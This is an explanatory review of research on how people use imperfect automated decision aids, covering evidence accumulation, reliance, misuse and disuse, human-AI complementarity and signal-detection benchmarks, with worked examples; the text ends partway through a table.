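# Imperfect automated decision aids in tasks where evidence builds up: when a more accurate aid improves human decisions

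## Decision aids, gathered evidence and what counts as an improvement

An automated decision aid recommends an answer or points to a likely target, and leaves the final decision to a person. Air traffic controllers, doctors and luggage screeners work with such aids, which are sometimes wrong. For more than forty years, researchers have studied how people use automation. Part of that research concerns aids that are right more often than their users, in tasks where the user watches or probes a situation for a while before deciding.

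A radar operator has six other ships on the screen, one of which is hostile. The hostile ship is either closing in on the operator's ship or shadowing it from a distance. Harmless ships also drift closer or run parallel for a while, so the operator cannot identify the hostile one at a glance. The operator turns several times, watching which ship responds each time. An aid then highlights the ship most likely to be the threat, and it is usually right. The operator can accept the highlight, keep manoeuvring to check it, or name a different ship, but cannot be sure whether the aid is wrong this time. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested people on a laboratory version of this task.

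### Two meanings of "evidence accumulation"

Psychologists use "evidence accumulation" to mean both a mental process that lasts seconds and a longer process in which a person acts to obtain each new observation.

An air traffic control experiment illustrates how evidence can build up in the mind. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021), participants had eight seconds to judge whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come too close to each other. They could not steer the aircraft. The speeds and positions were on the screen from the start, but participants needed time to take them in. On the usual account, each moment of looking yields a noisy impression that favours one answer or the other, and the person responds once the impressions add up to enough support for one answer. *An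 illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) explains the models that describe this process mathematically. In these evidence-accumulation models, evidence for each answer grows at some speed (the accumulation rate) until one answer reaches the amount required for a response (the threshold). Researchers cannot observe this evidence directly, so they infer it from the answers people give and the time they take.

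The radar operator has to gather the evidence. Each move produces a new observation, and the operator revises a provisional view of which ship is hostile, then either stops or moves again. This is called dynamic decision making. Patton and colleagues compare the operator to a doctor who starts a treatment and uses the patient's response to revise the diagnosis. Each move affects what the next observation can show, so a badly chosen move may reveal little. The operator also has to remember how the ships responded to earlier moves, which Patton and colleagues regard as a heavy extra load. Because the observations come one at a time, an experimenter can count them.

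Compare a one-shot judgement on fixed information. In experiments that Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Framework of Automation Use*, people saw a photograph of terrain for about three quarters of a second and then said whether it contained a soldier, who was sometimes well camouflaged. They could take as long as they liked to answer, but the photograph was gone, and more time brought no more evidence. In the aircraft task a person who waits another second gets another second of looking. In the ship task a person who makes another move gets another observation. Both are evidence-accumulation tasks, because the person decides when to stop and answer, and the rule behind that decision is the stopping rule. (The line is not perfectly sharp. Impressions presumably build up in the mind during a glimpse of a photograph too, only too briefly for anyone to choose how many to collect.)

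The two meanings also overlap, because the operator makes a small judgement, lasting a second or two, after every move. But results from one kind of task do not necessarily apply to the other. For example, even if advice speeds up an eight-second judgement about aircraft, an operator with an aid may not stop manoeuvring five moves sooner.

### Reliability, compliance, misuse and disuse

An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which its recommendation is correct. Unaided accuracy is the share of cases the person gets right with no aid, and aided accuracy is the share the person gets right when the advice is available. In the ship task, the aid scored the same movements that the operator saw, so it grew more reliable as the movements accumulated. An operator who stopped early therefore also got worse advice. A single reliability percentage for such an aid is an average over early and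 late stops.

Compliance, the share of cases in which the person's final answer agrees with the aid, is easy to measure but easily misread. Suppose an aid is right in 87 cases out of 100. One operator follows it in those 87 and overrules it in the other 13. A second operator follows it in 74 of the cases where it is right and in all 13 where it is wrong. Both have a compliance of 87%, but the first operator gets at least 87 cases right and the second gets 74. Compliance is much more informative when researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice.

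Agreement can also occur without any influence. If an operator is right half the time and never looks at this aid, the two will still agree in 43 or 44 cases out of 100 because both have found the right ship, assuming that their successes are unrelated. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. In 20 of them, people answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, which helps to distinguish influence from coincidental agreement. This procedure is simple enough with a photograph, but it would be awkward in the ship task because asking for a first answer would interrupt the gathering of evidence.

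Misuse means following advice that is wrong, and disuse means rejecting advice that is right. The terms come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who used misuse for overreliance on automation and disuse for its neglect or underuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits of the automation.

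Researchers score misuse and disuse in different ways. Dzindolet and colleagues judge the policy, so relying on an aid is misuse when ignoring it would give better results, and ignoring it is disuse when relying on it would give better results. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues score each case by its outcome. They acknowledge in a footnote that a person who always follows an aid that is more likely to be right than they are may be doing the best thing available, yet still commits misuse every time the aid errs. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the same point with a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Hardly anyone would fault that person for deferring when unsure, but case-by-case scoring counts the deference as inappropriate on the one occasion in 100,000 when the AI is wrong.

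The policy view seems clearly better for judging people, and Fok and Weld recommend it, but it is harder to apply because it requires estimating how likely the person and the aid each were to be right. The case-by-case count requires only the answers, and the three scoring schemes that Raees and Papangelis found in their 22 experiments all work this way. Misuse counted case by case doesn't measure whether the person chose well. For example, if an operator with 50% unaided accuracy cannot tell the good recommendations of an 87% reliable aid from the bad ones, the best policy is to follow all of them, even though following each wrong one counts as misuse.

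The tally is also hard to interpret without knowing the aid's reliability. With the soldier photographs, Dzindolet and colleagues estimated an error rate of 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, and concluded that people were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it. That is true of the rates, but the number of each kind of error also depends on how often the aid is right. If those rates hold for an aid with 90% reliability, 100 photographs bring 10 wrong recommendations and about 3 errors of misuse, against 90 right recommendations and about 12 errors of disuse. With 60% reliability, there would be more errors of misuse (about 11) than of disuse (about 8). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI with 75% accuracy. Participants who overrode its advice introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one, while someone who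 overrode that AI at random would, on average, reject three right recommendations for every wrong one.

### Better than the person, or better than the aid

Suppose an operator alone finds the hostile ship in 50% of cases, the aid is 87% reliable, and the operator with the aid finds the ship in 75% of cases. The example is invented, but the figures are close to those that Patton and colleagues obtained. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on whether the 75% is compared with the operator's 50% or the aid's 87%.

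The gain over the person is aided accuracy minus unaided accuracy, here 75 − 50 = 25 percentage points. The gain over the aid is aided accuracy minus the aid's reliability, here 75 − 87 = −12 percentage points. The aid helped the operator a great deal, but the operator's final answers were still less accurate than the aid's recommendations. The operator must have overturned at least 12 correct recommendations in every 100 cases, and more if they also corrected some of the aid's errors.

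Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024) call a positive gain over the person "human augmentation". Their stricter term, "human-AI synergy", requires the pair to beat whichever does better alone. When the aid is better than the person, synergy means a positive gain over the aid. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference between augmentation and synergy with an experiment that used the same design and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

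| Case | Unaided accuracy | Reliability | Aided accuracy | Gain over the person | Gain over the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship operator (invented) | 50% | 87% | 75% | +25 points | −12 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

The pair showed synergy only on the bird pictures, where people alone were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The pair's gain over the person alone was larger on the hotel reviews, but there the pair did worse than the AI alone.

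The relevant comparison depends on whether a person has to make the decision. If law or safety rules require a person to name the hostile ship, the realistic alternative to an aided operator is an unaided one, and finding 25 more ships per 100 is a large improvement. If an organisation is free to let the aid decide alone, the relevant figure is the 12 ships per 100 lost by having an aided operator decide instead. The organisation may still accept that loss to have a person present for situations in which nobody has tested the aid.

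The two comparisons often give different results. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, the gain over the person rose to 0.74 and the shortfall against the AI grew to 0.54. In the same team's newer analysis, which covers generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), the gain over people alone was similarly 0.53 and the shortfall against the better performer was 0.35. Only 171 of its 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the comparison with the better performer. Neither analysis is specific to evidence-accumulation tasks. The 2026 analysis also leaves out rule-based aids, so it would have excluded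 the aid in the ship task, which simply counted suspicious movements.

### Accuracy, time and the amount of evidence

An aid can change how often a person is right, how long they take, and how much evidence they gather before answering. Any of these can change without the others. One operator might be as accurate as before but make four fewer moves. Another might make the usual number of moves but pause longer after each, because they now have a highlight to weigh as well. Fok and Weld allow for this by counting a person and an aid together as better than either alone if the pair reaches its decisions with less time or effort. Vaccaro and colleagues put speed and accuracy on one statistical scale to pool their experiments, but warn that this does not make the two equivalent for practical decisions.

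Time and accuracy are also linked by the speed-accuracy trade-off, meaning that people who decide sooner make more mistakes, other things being equal. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration for choices to a 1911 experiment in which people judged which of two lines was longer. The trade-off arises because observations are noisy. Any single one may mislead, but the misleading ones tend to cancel out over many observations.

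Suppose only two ships are under suspicion and each observation points to the hostile one with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. An operator who decides after one observation is right 70% of the time. Going by the majority of three observations raises this to 78%, of five to 84% and of nine to 90%. Each further pair of observations improves accuracy by less than the pair before it but takes just as much time. The same reasoning applies to the noisy impressions that build up in the mind over a few seconds, where a higher threshold for deciding has the same effect as more observations.

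How much evidence to gather depends on how much harm errors and delays would do. Heitz describes how Abraham Wald and others treated this problem in the mid-twentieth century, and gives the example of testing whether a batch of goods has too many defects. Examining each item takes time and effort, so the aim is to examine as few as the acceptable error rate allows.

An aid complicates this trade-off because it adds information. Good advice may make an operator both faster and more accurate, since the trade-off rules that out only when the quality of the evidence is fixed. But an operator may also feel sure sooner, and so stop sooner, just because a ship is yellow. In the calculation above, someone who stops after three observations instead of nine takes a third of the time and loses 12 points of accuracy, with no change in skill. Heitz warns that a single average for time and a single average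 for accuracy mix people's ability with how cautious they chose to be. A claim that an aid speeds up decisions therefore means little unless we also know how accurate those faster decisions are.

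## Why an aid that is more accurate than its user may still not help

An aid affects accuracy only through the final answers people give when using it. A person may reject good advice and be wrong, or catch the aid's mistake and be right. A person's accuracy with the aid can therefore be higher than the aid's reliability, or lower than the person's accuracy alone.

### Two conditions for an improvement

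Call the aid's reliability r. A final answer can be right because the aid was right and the person agreed with it. It can also be right because the aid was wrong, the person rejected its advice, and the answer they gave instead was correct. Adding the two gives:

aided accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b × c

Here a is the share of right recommendations that the person agrees with, b is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects, and c is the chance that the answer the person gives instead is right. In a task with two possible answers, c is 1 because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

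If an aid is 80% reliable, and a person agrees with 90% of its right recommendations and rejects half of its wrong ones, aided accuracy with two possible answers is 72 + 10 = 82%. If the task is instead to find one hostile ship among six, and the person who rejects a highlight picks blindly from the other five, c is 0.2. Per 100 trials, only 2 of the 10 justified rejections then lead to the right ship, and aided accuracy is 72 + 2 = 74%.

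The pair beats the person if the sum exceeds unaided accuracy, so someone who is right 70% of the time alone gains in both versions of the task. Subtracting r from the sum shows when the pair beats the aid:

gain over the aid = (1 − r) × b × c − r × (1 − a)

The person's net effect on the aid's accuracy is the number of its errors they correct minus the number of its right recommendations they overturn. With two answers, this is 10 − 8, a gain of 2 points. With six ships, it is 2 − 8, a loss of 6 points.

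As an aid becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a person using it to outperform it, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct advice to reject by mistake. In a two-answer task with an aid of accuracy r, the person must be more than r/(1 − r) times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. This threshold is 2.3 for a 70% accurate aid, 4 for an 80% aid and 9 for a 90% aid. Someone who rejects 45% of a 90% aid's wrong advice and 5% of its right advice is therefore no more accurate than the aid alone, despite being nine times as likely to reject wrong advice.

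*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases where the person and the aid disagree, because what people do when they already agree with the aid hardly matters. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated what happens when they disagree from ten datasets of two-answer judgements, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person's own judgement was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of these. In another 13% the person was right and the AI wrong, and people kept their own answer in 80% of these. Switching therefore gained about 7 points of accuracy and lost under 3, which left people some 4.5 points more accurate than without advice. But they rejected correct advice in about 14% of all cases and wrong advice in only about 10%, so they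 remained some 3.5 points less accurate than the AI.

### How considering good advice can lower accuracy

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) showed that a more accurate aid can even make its user less accurate, using a hypothetical example in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a 1989 paper that went online in 2013. The user solves 60% of problems alone, and the aid is right 70% of the time. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, and is equally likely to accept right and wrong ones. After rejecting a recommendation, the user must solve the problem in the time left and succeeds in only 40% of cases. Aided accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, which is lower than the 60% the user achieves alone.

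"Rejecting" advice here means setting it aside and working on the problem oneself, which may still produce the aid's answer. So the user ends up agreeing with 70% of the right recommendations (the half accepted at once, plus 40% of the rest) and corrects 20% of the wrong ones. The formula above gives 49% + 6%, or 55% again.

Aided accuracy falls below 60% only because of the assumption that the user becomes less accurate after rejecting advice. If the user still solved 60% of the problems after rejecting advice, aided accuracy would be 65%, between the user's and the aid's. If the user solved 50% of them, aided accuracy would be 60%, the same as without the aid.

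Lehner and colleagues chose the 40% figure as an illustration and did not measure it. Such a drop is plausible under a hard deadline, as in the eight-second aircraft task, where considering the advice leaves less time to examine the aircraft. Without a deadline, the user can take longer, so the decision is delayed instead. A sensible user would also avoid the drop in a task with two possible answers, since tossing a coin after each rejection would be right half the time and bring the total back to 60%. The paradox therefore requires both time pressure and enough possible answers that a hurried attempt can do worse than a coin toss.

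Lehner and colleagues also defended the assumption that the user can't tell good advice from bad. They argued that rejecting it means claiming that the less accurate problem solver can outperform the more accurate one before even starting on the problem. This seems too strong, because a driver can see that a navigation system is directing them down a closed road without knowing the best route. Another objection was that users may learn something from inspecting an aid's reasoning even when they reject its conclusion. Lehner and colleagues replied that a system could show the same information without recommending anything. That is a fair point about which part of the system is responsible for the benefit, but it leaves open whether people do better with the whole system than without it.

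### Which advice people reject matters more than how much

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how far accuracy can vary when compliance stays the same. In its example, each case has two possible answers, the aid is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a person follows it in 70. If the 30 recommendations the person rejects are the 30 wrong ones, the person gets every case right. If the 30 rejected recommendations are all right, the person's accuracy falls to 40%. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad would on average follow 49 right recommendations and reject 9 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 58%.

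If people cannot tell the aid's right advice from its wrong advice, their accuracy rises steadily as they follow it more often, and matches the aid's only when they always follow it. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that people who often reject a good aid's advice cannot be more accurate than the aid, however well they spot its errors. An aid that is 90% accurate is wrong in 10 of every 100 decisions, so anyone who rejects its advice in more than 20 of them must overturn more right advice than wrong.

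Selectivity also recovers at least some of the lost accuracy for Lehner and colleagues' user. Suppose the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, and is still right only 40% of the time after rejecting advice. Aided accuracy rises from 55% to 66%. Some of this gain comes from accepting more advice overall (58% instead of half), but a user who accepted 58% of the advice indiscriminately would reach only 57%. In another of their examples, the aid is right just 55% of the time, less often than the user, but the user accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice. Together they reach 68%, more than the moderately selective user reaches with the 70% aid.

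People can also decide when to use the aid by judging which problems they would get wrong on their own. If a user can predict with 70% accuracy whether they would solve a given problem, and uses the 70% accurate aid only when they expect to fail, the pair reaches 74%, which is better than the aid alone, even if the user has no idea where the aid makes mistakes. This calculation assumes that the prediction takes no time and that the aid is as likely to be right on problems the user finds hard as on those the user finds easy.

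### Errors that the person and the aid share

That last assumption is often false. A person can correct an aid only when the aid is wrong and the person is, or could be, right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls these cases the "opportunity", and their number depends on how much the person's errors overlap with the aid's. The possibilities for a person who is right in 60 cases out of 100 and an aid that is right in 70 are as follows.

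| How errors overlap | Both right | Only the aid right | Only the person right | Both wrong | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Errors unrelated | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 88 |
| As much as possible | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

In the bottom row, the user is never right where the aid is wrong, so overruling the aid can only do harm. Lehner and colleagues considered this case and called the effect of overlap small, a fall from 68% to 67%. But their comparison also changed how accurate the user is after rejecting advice. If that accuracy stays at 60% on average, a user who accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice falls from 74% with unrelated errors, which is above the aid's 70%, to 67% with full overlap, which is below it.

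A person and an aid are likely to make overlapping errors whenever they use the same evidence. They do in the ship task, so a harmless ship that happened to shadow the operator for several turns would look suspicious to both. People's errors can also overlap heavily with those of language models. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models from 2025. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of social science results. They also tried several prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

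Shared evidence does further damage if the person mistakes the aid's agreement for independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83% if they rest on separate evidence. If both come from the same reading of the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who treats them as independent will believe it is 83%.

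In the model that Amin and colleagues build on this idea, the person and the AI each average a set of noisy cues, and the person combines the two averages as if no cue appeared in both. If the person already has less than half of the AI's cues, the AI's advice still helps on average. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person do worse than they would alone, because counting the shared cues twice does more harm than the few new cues do good. For example, if the person already has three quarters of the AI's cues and little other information, the AI helps only if it is more than half as precise as the person. An AI that is more precise than such a person therefore always helps, and only users of weak aids are harmed.

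Designers might respond by building aids whose errors differ from people's. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested this with 596 people who estimated ages from photographs, predicted reoffending or predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Some received advice from a human-like aid that erred where most people err, and others from an equally accurate, complementary aid that erred only where most people are right. People initially disagreed with the complementary aid in 57% of cases, against 26% for the human-like one, so it had far more chances to change an answer. But they took its opposing advice only 26% of the time, against 43% for the human-like aid, and they judged it less accurate and less useful. It improved their accuracy only slightly more than the human-like aid did. An aid with complementary errors makes mistakes that look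 absurd to its users, which may be why they discount its good advice too.

### The most that a binary aid can add

Even a person who uses advice perfectly may gain little from it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the upper limit on the benefit from aids with only two outputs, such as an alarm and silence. They measured performance as sensitivity (d′), the number of standard deviations between the average impressions that two kinds of case produce, such as dangerous and harmless ones. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell them apart.

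To use such an aid best, a person should require less evidence from their own observation before reporting danger after an alarm, and more after silence. In one of their examples, the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, dangerous and harmless cases are equally common, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where harmless cases average −0.5 and dangerous ones +0.5, a person working alone should report danger when their observation is above −0.69. With the aid, they should lower that cutoff to −1.32 after an alarm and raise it to 0.31 after silence.

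Meyer and Kuchar searched for the settings that give the highest combined sensitivity, and found that a simple formula comes close to it:

best combined d′ ≈ √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid² − 0.3 × d′ of person × d′ of aid)

The table gives the values they computed for a person with a d′ of 1. This d′ corresponds to 69% accuracy if the two kinds of case are equally common and the person favours neither answer. The other percentages use the same conversion.

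| Aid's d′ | Aid alone | Best combined d′ | Person and aid at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.08 | 71% |
| 1 | 69% | 1.3 | 74% |
| 2 | 84% | 2.06 | 85% |

With the strong aid, the pair is about 16 points more accurate than the person alone, but less than a point more accurate than the aid alone. The weak aid barely helps this person. The pair clearly outperforms both the person and the aid only when the two are about equally accurate, and even then by only 5 points. These gains are upper limits because the calculation assumes that the person and the aid have unrelated information.

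Meyer and Kuchar varied the distance between the two cutoffs to see what happens when people give an aid the wrong weight. The person ignores the aid when the distance is zero and merely copies it when the distance is very large. Giving too much weight to an aid that is worse than the person lowers performance below the unaided level, towards the aid's own. Giving too little weight to a better aid loses much of the possible gain, but in this model the person still performs better than they would alone. Unlike the user in the Lehner paradox, the person in this model always falls back on their own observations and loses no time by consulting the aid. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tend to make both mistakes.

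### Why people might not always follow the better aid

A person can avoid all these losses by accepting every recommendation. Then a is 1, b is 0, and aided accuracy equals r. If the aid is more accurate than the person, this policy guarantees a gain over the person of r minus unaided accuracy, and it takes no skill at spotting errors. However, it gives no gain over the aid alone. Lehner and colleagues concluded that an aid might be most useful as an automated decision maker.

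Policies that mix the two judgements have no such guarantee. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied two-answer tasks in which each party states a probability and is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They proved that any fixed rule for combining the probabilities, unless it essentially always defers to the same party, will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party. This covers averaging and deferring to whoever is more confident. The only exception is that a rule may defer to a party that is completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough. Suppose a person is 95% sure in 100 cases and right in 95 of them, and the aid disagrees in exactly the 5 where the person is wrong. The person is calibrated, but overruling the aid would be a mistake every time. The theorem concerns the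 worst case, and it does not apply when someone has learned from past results which party to trust in which cases.

There are still good reasons not to follow a more accurate aid every time. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some errors are much worse than others. If 10 of 100 pairs of aircraft are on course for a conflict, an aid that never gives a warning is 90% accurate. A controller who catches 9 of the 10 conflicts and raises 18 false alarms is only 81% accurate. But if a missed conflict is as bad as 20 false alarms, the aid's errors are, in total, more than five times as bad as the controller's.

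People also may not know that the aid is better, because it is new or was tested under different conditions. Byun and Wilder asked when a person who is unsure how well an AI's predictions track the truth can be certain that using them will not make their decisions worse. If the AI's errors are unrelated or opposite to the person's, the person only needs to know that the predictions have at least some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors overlap, the AI must be good enough, and the person's own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the overlap. A person who knew how good the AI was could benefit from any new information in its predictions.

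Finally, the person may know something that the aid doesn't. Amin and colleagues mention a doctor's observations at the bedside, which may never enter the data that an AI uses. Suppose an aid is right in 87 of 100 cases, but 10 of the 100 are of a recognisable kind in which the aid gets only 4 right and the person would get 7. If the person decides those 10 cases and follows the aid in the rest, accuracy rises to 90%. The exception has to stay narrow, though. The aid is right in 92% of the other 90 cases, and if the person would still be right in only 70% of them, overruling the aid in 14 of them cancels the gain.

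## How well people combine an aid's advice with fixed evidence

Meyer and Kuchar's upper limits describe someone who uses an aid perfectly. To find out how close real people come to these limits, psychologists have mostly used tasks with fixed evidence, in which a person judges one picture at a time. An experimenter can then calculate what an ideal user would have scored with the same eyesight and the same aid.

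### The best response to a cue

Suppose a person has to say whether a speckled image contains more orange or more blue. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements and the source of d′, treats the person's impression of each image as a number that is higher the more orange the image looks. If these numbers average +1 for mostly orange images and −1 for mostly blue ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the person's d′ is 2.

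The person answers "orange" whenever the impression lies above some cutoff. With the cutoff at 0, halfway between the averages, they are right 84% of the time. A higher cutoff means fewer blue images mistaken for orange and more orange images missed, while d′ stays the same. (The cutoff is different from the threshold in an evidence-accumulation model. It separates one answer from the other, and has no bearing on how much evidence the person collects.)

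Researchers estimate d′ from the hit rate, which here is the share of orange images called orange, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of blue images called orange. They calculate d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

As in Meyer and Kuchar's example, the cutoff should move after each cue from the aid. If both kinds of error are equally bad, its best position, as the online supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets it out, is:

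c* = ln(β*) / d′

Here β* is the odds against a signal (an orange image, in this example) once the cue is known, and c* is the distance of the cutoff from the halfway point. Suppose the two colours are equally common and a 93% reliable aid reports "orange". The odds against orange are 7 to 93, so β* is 0.075, its logarithm is −2.59, and c* is −2.59 / 2 = −1.29. After "blue", the cutoff should move to +1.29. The person should therefore overrule "orange" only when what they see is at least 13 times as likely to come from a blue image as from an orange one.

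Of 1,000 images, the aid gets about 930 right and 70 wrong. With these cutoffs, the person corrects 27 of the 70 errors and overturns 10 of the 930 right answers, which brings accuracy to 94.7%. That is more than 10 percentage points better than the person alone, but less than 2 points better than the aid alone.

An aid can offer more than a bare "orange" or "blue" if it also reports how strong its evidence is. The ideal user then averages the aid's reading with their own impression, giving each a weight in proportion to its d′. If the two judgements are independent, the result is:

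combined d′ = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

An unbiased aid with 93% reliability has a d′ of 3, so the combined d′ is √(4 + 9) = 3.6, or 96.4% accuracy. This is nearly 2 percentage points higher than the person could achieve by making the best use of the aid's verdict alone, because they can now tell how strong the evidence behind each verdict is.

### Seven models and one 93% reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran almost exactly this experiment. Their participants, mostly students, played geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral. The samples were images of blue and orange dots in which each pixel had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. After practising with and without an aid, everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every image whether they had been right. Participants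 knew from the instructions that the aid was 93% reliable and that they were free to disagree with it. The aid's advice appeared for one second, followed by the image.

In Experiment 1 (40 people), the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In Experiment 2 (37 people), it gave only the colour. Experiment 3 (36 people) brought back the number and added a score, with 5 points gained for each right answer and 5 lost for each wrong one.

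The aid helped in all three, raising sensitivity by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58. The hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a rise in accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. Participants using the aid were still about 3 points less accurate than the aid alone, even though they knew how reliable it was and could have matched it by copying its advice.

Bartlett and McCarley then compared these scores with the predictions of seven models of how a person and an aid might reach a joint answer. They calculated each prediction from the participants' unaided sensitivity and the aid's sensitivity. The table shows how far the predictions were above or below people's actual d′ with the aid, across all three experiments.

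| How the joint answer comes about | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the two graded readings, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Average the two graded readings with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Move the cutoff by the best amount after each cue | +0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if person and aid both judge it blue | +0.46 |
| Let whichever is more sensitive decide every time | +0.29 |
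| When they disagree, side with the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

People came closest to the model that sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements. This model is called probability matching, after people's habit in guessing games of choosing an option about as often as it turns out to be right. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it to predict roughly how well people will do with a planned aid.

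Probability matching is a poor description of how the participants decided, however. A person who deferred to the aid in 93% of disagreements would give answers that leaned very heavily towards its verdicts. The participants' answers leaned far less, and slightly less than even the coin-tossing model predicts. They overruled the aid much more often than a probability matcher would, but chose better when to do so, and the two differences roughly cancelled out in the overall score.

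Bartlett and McCarley fitted a model in which each person could set any cutoff after each cue. The average cutoffs were −0.54 after "orange" and +0.60 after "blue", while the best cutoffs for these participants were −1.19 and +1.19. People moved their cutoffs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Earlier studies had also found that people shift too little. This fits a more general tendency, known as "sluggish beta", for people to adjust their cutoffs too little when signals become more common or penalties for errors increase.

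For the person in the worked example, moving halfway means a cutoff of −0.65 after "orange" instead of −1.29. This person corrects 45 of the aid's 70 errors, far more than the ideal user's 27. But they also overturn 46 of its 930 right answers, where the ideal user overturns 10. Accuracy comes to 92.8%, just below the aid's own. Judged only by the errors they catch, people who use an aid in this way look admirably vigilant. (The actual participants averaged less than 92.8%, presumably in part because an average shift hides people who barely moved their cutoffs at all.)

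Participants also seem to have ignored the numbers that came with the verdicts, since they did no better with the numbers than without them. Difficulty working out the ideal weights can't explain this, because weighting both readings equally would have worked almost as well. Even a crude rule would have helped, such as following the aid when its number was high and relying on their own judgment when it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people ignored the numbers to avoid the effort of reading and remembering them.

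Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether the number was hard to interpret by showing the 93% reliable aid's certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal phrase, or a phrase combined with a visual scale. Performance was similar with all five formats, and again close to what the least efficient models predicted.

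McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of human collaborators came substantially closer to their ideal performance than people paired with an aid whose d′ was 3. This suggests that people are reluctant to use the aid rather than generally unable to combine two opinions. But human partners may also be easier to weigh. Two people are often about equally good, in which case equal weights are ideal, whereas an aid with a d′ of 3 deserves more weight than most of its users.

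### Why better aids bring larger losses

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) had participants work alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Sensitivity improved with the 85% and 96% aids but not with the 60% aid. Efficiency, meaning how close people came to the best possible result with the aid they had, fell as the aid became more reliable, from nearly ideal with the 60% aid to very low with the 96% aid.

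This reversal is called "ironic efficiency." Bartlett (2018) explains in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that the ideal strategy approaches ignoring the aid as its advice becomes less informative. Someone inclined to ignore aids will therefore look close to ideal when the aid is bad, but fall well short of ideal when it is good. The reversal doesn't mean that people used the poor aid more skillfully.

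The formula for the best cutoff shows how expensive. The figures below are for the same person as before, with a d′ of 2.

| Aid's reliability | Best cutoff shift | Accuracy ignoring the aid | Accuracy with half the best shift | Accuracy with the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| 85% | 0.87 | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
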